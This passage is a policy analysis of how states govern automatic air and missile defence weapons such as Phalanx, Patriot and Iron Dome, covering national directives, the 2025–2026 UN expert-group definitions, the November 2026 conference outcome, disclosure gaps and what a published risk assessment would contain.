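The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept this arrangement. The 2012 exemption had excluded weapons that select humans as targets, while the new one covers weapons that engage "materiel targets". Taken literally, that term includes crewed aircraft, so the new wording does not protect aircrews. The revision also extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Sari still cited the 2023 version in a 2026 working paper, so the department had apparently not replaced it by then.

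There are good reasons for the lighter treatment. The Dutch peace organisation PAX points out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the user of such a weapon is on the spot and can switch it off if the surroundings change. For a gun that fires only at projectiles, a committee in Washington would cause delay and probably add little knowledge.

The argument against the exemption is that human supervision is weakest during a saturation attack, because operators can give each track only a few seconds of attention. The exemption also depends on the kind of attack a weapon is meant to stop, but the weapon may hit other things by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003 when it was meant to stop missiles and shot down two jets.

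The 2023 extension to uncrewed boats is the hardest part to defend, because two of the usual arguments for automatic fire do not apply. There is no user on board, and there are no sailors who will die if a missile gets through. Yet the boat may be sailing through a busy strait under an airliner route.

### Britain, Germany and Israel

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this involvement could be real-time supervision or control through settings that people choose beforehand. A captain who sets a Phalanx's limits at dusk might therefore satisfy the policy for the whole night. Lord Astor's 2014 statement to Parliament that a human must authorise weapons release seems much stricter.

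Germany set out principles for military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN, including human responsibility, traceability, reliability throughout a system's life, and measures against bias. These are sensible, but an outsider could not work out from them when a Mantis crew may let its guns fire automatically.

In its 2024 submission, Israel argued that weapons based on this kind of technology may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity. Iron Dome is good evidence for that claim, but it does not show which mode its crews use.

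These governments disagree on whether these weapons are autonomous. Under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it. At UN talks in March 2025, Germany wanted to reserve the term for weapons "completely removed from human control". A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under the American definition but not the German one.

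### How the UN talks have treated existing defences

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant setting out what an agreement might contain before deciding whether it would be legally binding.

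In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, listed whether to include "existing (defensive) systems" among the controversial points. Much of the argument was over small changes to the definition. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), Germany asked to insert the word "further", so that the text would cover only weapons that allow no further human intervention after activation. That would have excluded most missile defences, since a supervisor can usually stop them. Israel wanted to add the word "independently" to exclude what it called "automated weapons". It gave precision-guided munitions as its example and did not mention Iron Dome.

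The ICRC argued in the same debate for a broad definition, since a treaty could cover a weapon without banning it.

Another dispute concerned the verb "identify". In November 2024 the group had provisionally settled on systems that "identify and/or select" targets (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some states wanted the definition to require a system to identify, select and engage targets. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that some delegations took "identify" to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others took it to mean drawing up the profile. If a system had to identify targets in the second sense, a Phalanx would not qualify, because people write its criteria and its crew sets the speed range.

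The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, but it included those for which a human operator sets the target parameters. It also left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could have become an exemption for missile defence.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without intervention by the operator.

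Just before the adoption, the chairman put on record the group's understanding that whether a system falls under this wording depends on what it can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or function and had not adopted them. A state therefore cannot exclude the Phalanx from the definition just by calling it defensive. Iron Dome is less clear, because an interceptor that could engage only rockets might not meet the condition about loss of life.

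The report excludes a system from its definition when people have chosen the specific target or group of targets. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway said that one particular enemy vehicle or one convoy on one road would qualify, but "enemy vehicles" in general would not. Israel argued that the essential question was who determines the target. For air defence, this seems to mean that the same Patriot battery falls outside the definition when an officer picks a track and orders the shot, but inside it when the computer chooses among all the tracks that meet its criteria.

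Sari sees a difficulty for networked defences in the adopted text. It covers components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts covered those "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A distant radar may supply the track for one shot and have no part in the next, so states may be unable to say in advance what belongs to the weapon. They may then have to review sensors that are not weapons. This could be useful for air defence, because Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks that a review of a single battery would probably miss.

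### What the draft rules would require

The December draft included many of the controls campaigners had asked about. Under it, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also test it in realistic simulations, take steps against automation bias and make sure people can deactivate it in time. They must have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the laws of war.

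The word "internal" weakens the draft, because a state could follow all of it and publish nothing. The draft encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The duty to investigate also would not clearly cover friendly fire, since shooting down one's own jet by mistake does not normally violate the laws of war.

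The ICRC regretted the loss of another safeguard from earlier drafts, which had restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session, the ICRC asked the group to restore this restriction. It reasoned that a missile remains a military target, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. The rule is sound for choosing what a weapon may attack, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot computer had labelled the aircraft as a missile and the Tornado was itself a military object.

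Several states also wanted to limit what "control" commits them to. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that human control is a new term and not a requirement of existing law, and preferred to spell out existing duties and specific measures. Turkey said that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that it leaves room for autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person has authorised. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

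### The November 2026 decision

The experts' report went to a conference of the convention's parties in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and neither was in the text by half past three.

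The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so its legal force remains undecided, and the consensus requirement gives every party a veto. Løvold, who favours a treaty, called this a failure to launch negotiations. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, presented it as opening a path to an agreement, and the wording fits both descriptions. The decision gives owners of missile defences no new duty to explain anything, and the quoted wording does not settle whether a future instrument would cover those defences.

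### What states have disclosed

Governments have had other opportunities to explain themselves. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on a meeting with 20 states held less than a year after the campaigners' request. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) contains the Secretary-General's summary of submissions from governments. The table compares the public information about control over individual engagements with the information an outsider would still need.

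| Question | What states have made public | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises each shot? | Britain said a human must authorise release, even with the Phalanx. A US Army publication said an operator certifies each C-RAM target. | Whether this means giving an order or only having a chance to object |
| What limits apply in automatic mode? | Britain said a person always sets the parameters. | The parameters, how long they stay in force, and how near to air routes |
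| How well does identification work? | Pentagon testers have published summaries on IFF and on the training of Patriot crews. | Error rates for each type of aircraft |
| What has gone wrong? | Britain and the United States have released inquiries, some heavily redacted. | Near misses and engagements that crews stopped |
| Is the system lawful? | Some states say that they carry out legal reviews. | The findings on particular missile defences |

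States disclosed the most after their forces shot down the wrong aircraft. The inquiry into the Vincennes describes how a crew controlled one engagement in far more detail than any policy document does. But an inquiry covers one failure, and the campaigners wanted to know how states control every attack, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

The record is also very uneven, with much of it American and some of it British. The countries that have disclosed most can therefore look the most dangerous, which gives others a reason not to disclose.

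### What an adequate risk assessment would contain

A useful risk assessment would cover one system in one kind of place. A Phalanx gun would need one assessment for use in mid-ocean and another for use in a harbour beside an airport.

The assessment would begin with the system's operating limits. For each mode, the ministry would describe which combinations of speed, height and heading can trigger an attack, and what the system does with unknown tracks. It would also set out who may switch on automatic mode, for how long, and how close to civil air routes. It should list the outside radars and data links that can change a track's label.

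The ministry would then report test results by type of target, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one in the cases that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is tested on 10,000 harmless tracks: 9,000 airliners at cruising height, 960 military jets and 40 airliners climbing away from a nearby airport. It gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 0.12%. If 8 of those errors were climbing airliners, the system misidentified one in five of them. Even getting all 40 right would be weak evidence that the system is reliable for climbing airliners, because a system with a true error rate of 7% would have about a 5% chance of doing so.

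The section on identification faults would include how often friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query, how often the battery's own equipment fails, and how long a crew takes to notice. It should also list which safeguards can fail together, as they did when a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado.

Testers would measure the time left for a veto from the moment a label appears on the display to the last moment at which somebody can stop the weapon. They would need to report the shortest times and the times during attacks with many tracks, as well as the average, because the danger lies in those cases. Testers should also plant wrong labels in exercises without warning the crews and record how many they reject. This would show whether operators can question the machine in practice, which is one of Bode and Watts's three conditions for control.

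Armed forces do not publish the figures needed to calculate an error rate, so near-miss records need a common definition and a count of the hours spent in each mode. The ministry should also report the missiles that its restrictions would let through, because if it counted only wrong shots, a system that was never switched on would appear safest.

Finally, independent reviewers from outside the programme, with no stake in the result, should be able to check the assessment. Some of those who analysed the Vincennes tapes did have a stake. The reviewers would need the raw logs, the right to choose some of the test scenarios, and access to crews without their commanders present.

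### Secrecy and ways round it

Armed forces have valid reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew the lowest speed at which a gun fires automatically could attack with something slower. An enemy who knew how a battery recognises airliners could make a missile fly like an airliner. A published list would save attackers the trial and error that militants in Gaza have used against Iron Dome. An attacker who knew the reaction times could work out how many missiles to fire at once.

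These reasons apply to some figures much more than to others. A ministry could publish the share of airliners that a system misidentified in tests without revealing the rule the system used to identify them. It could give the time left for a veto as a range, or release near-miss totals after a two-year delay. A fleet's total hours in automatic mode over a year would be of little use to someone planning an attack next week. There seems to be little reason to hide from airlines whether a captain needs permission to use automatic mode near a civil airport they use.

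For the rest, reviewers with security clearance could read the full assessment and publish a shorter version. The United States already does something similar. Congress's audit office published its findings on the Dhahran failure within a year or so, and the Pentagon's testing office publishes criticisms of weapons that are still in service. A country without such bodies could give the task to a parliamentary committee or to experts from an ally that operates the same system.

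Crews may also be reluctant to report near misses, because a report may implicate a friend or a captain. Civil aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In the United States, pilots and controllers send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing what they describe. An air defence force could do the same and keep the reports classified. It would at least learn how often its crews stop a wrong engagement, which it may not know now.

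Manufacturers' secrets are a smaller obstacle. Turkey's objection concerned source code and training data, and a risk assessment need not disclose either. Embarrassment is probably a larger obstacle, though not a military one. A ministry that admits its gun might fire on an airliner invites awkward questions from parliament, airlines and, after an accident, lawyers.
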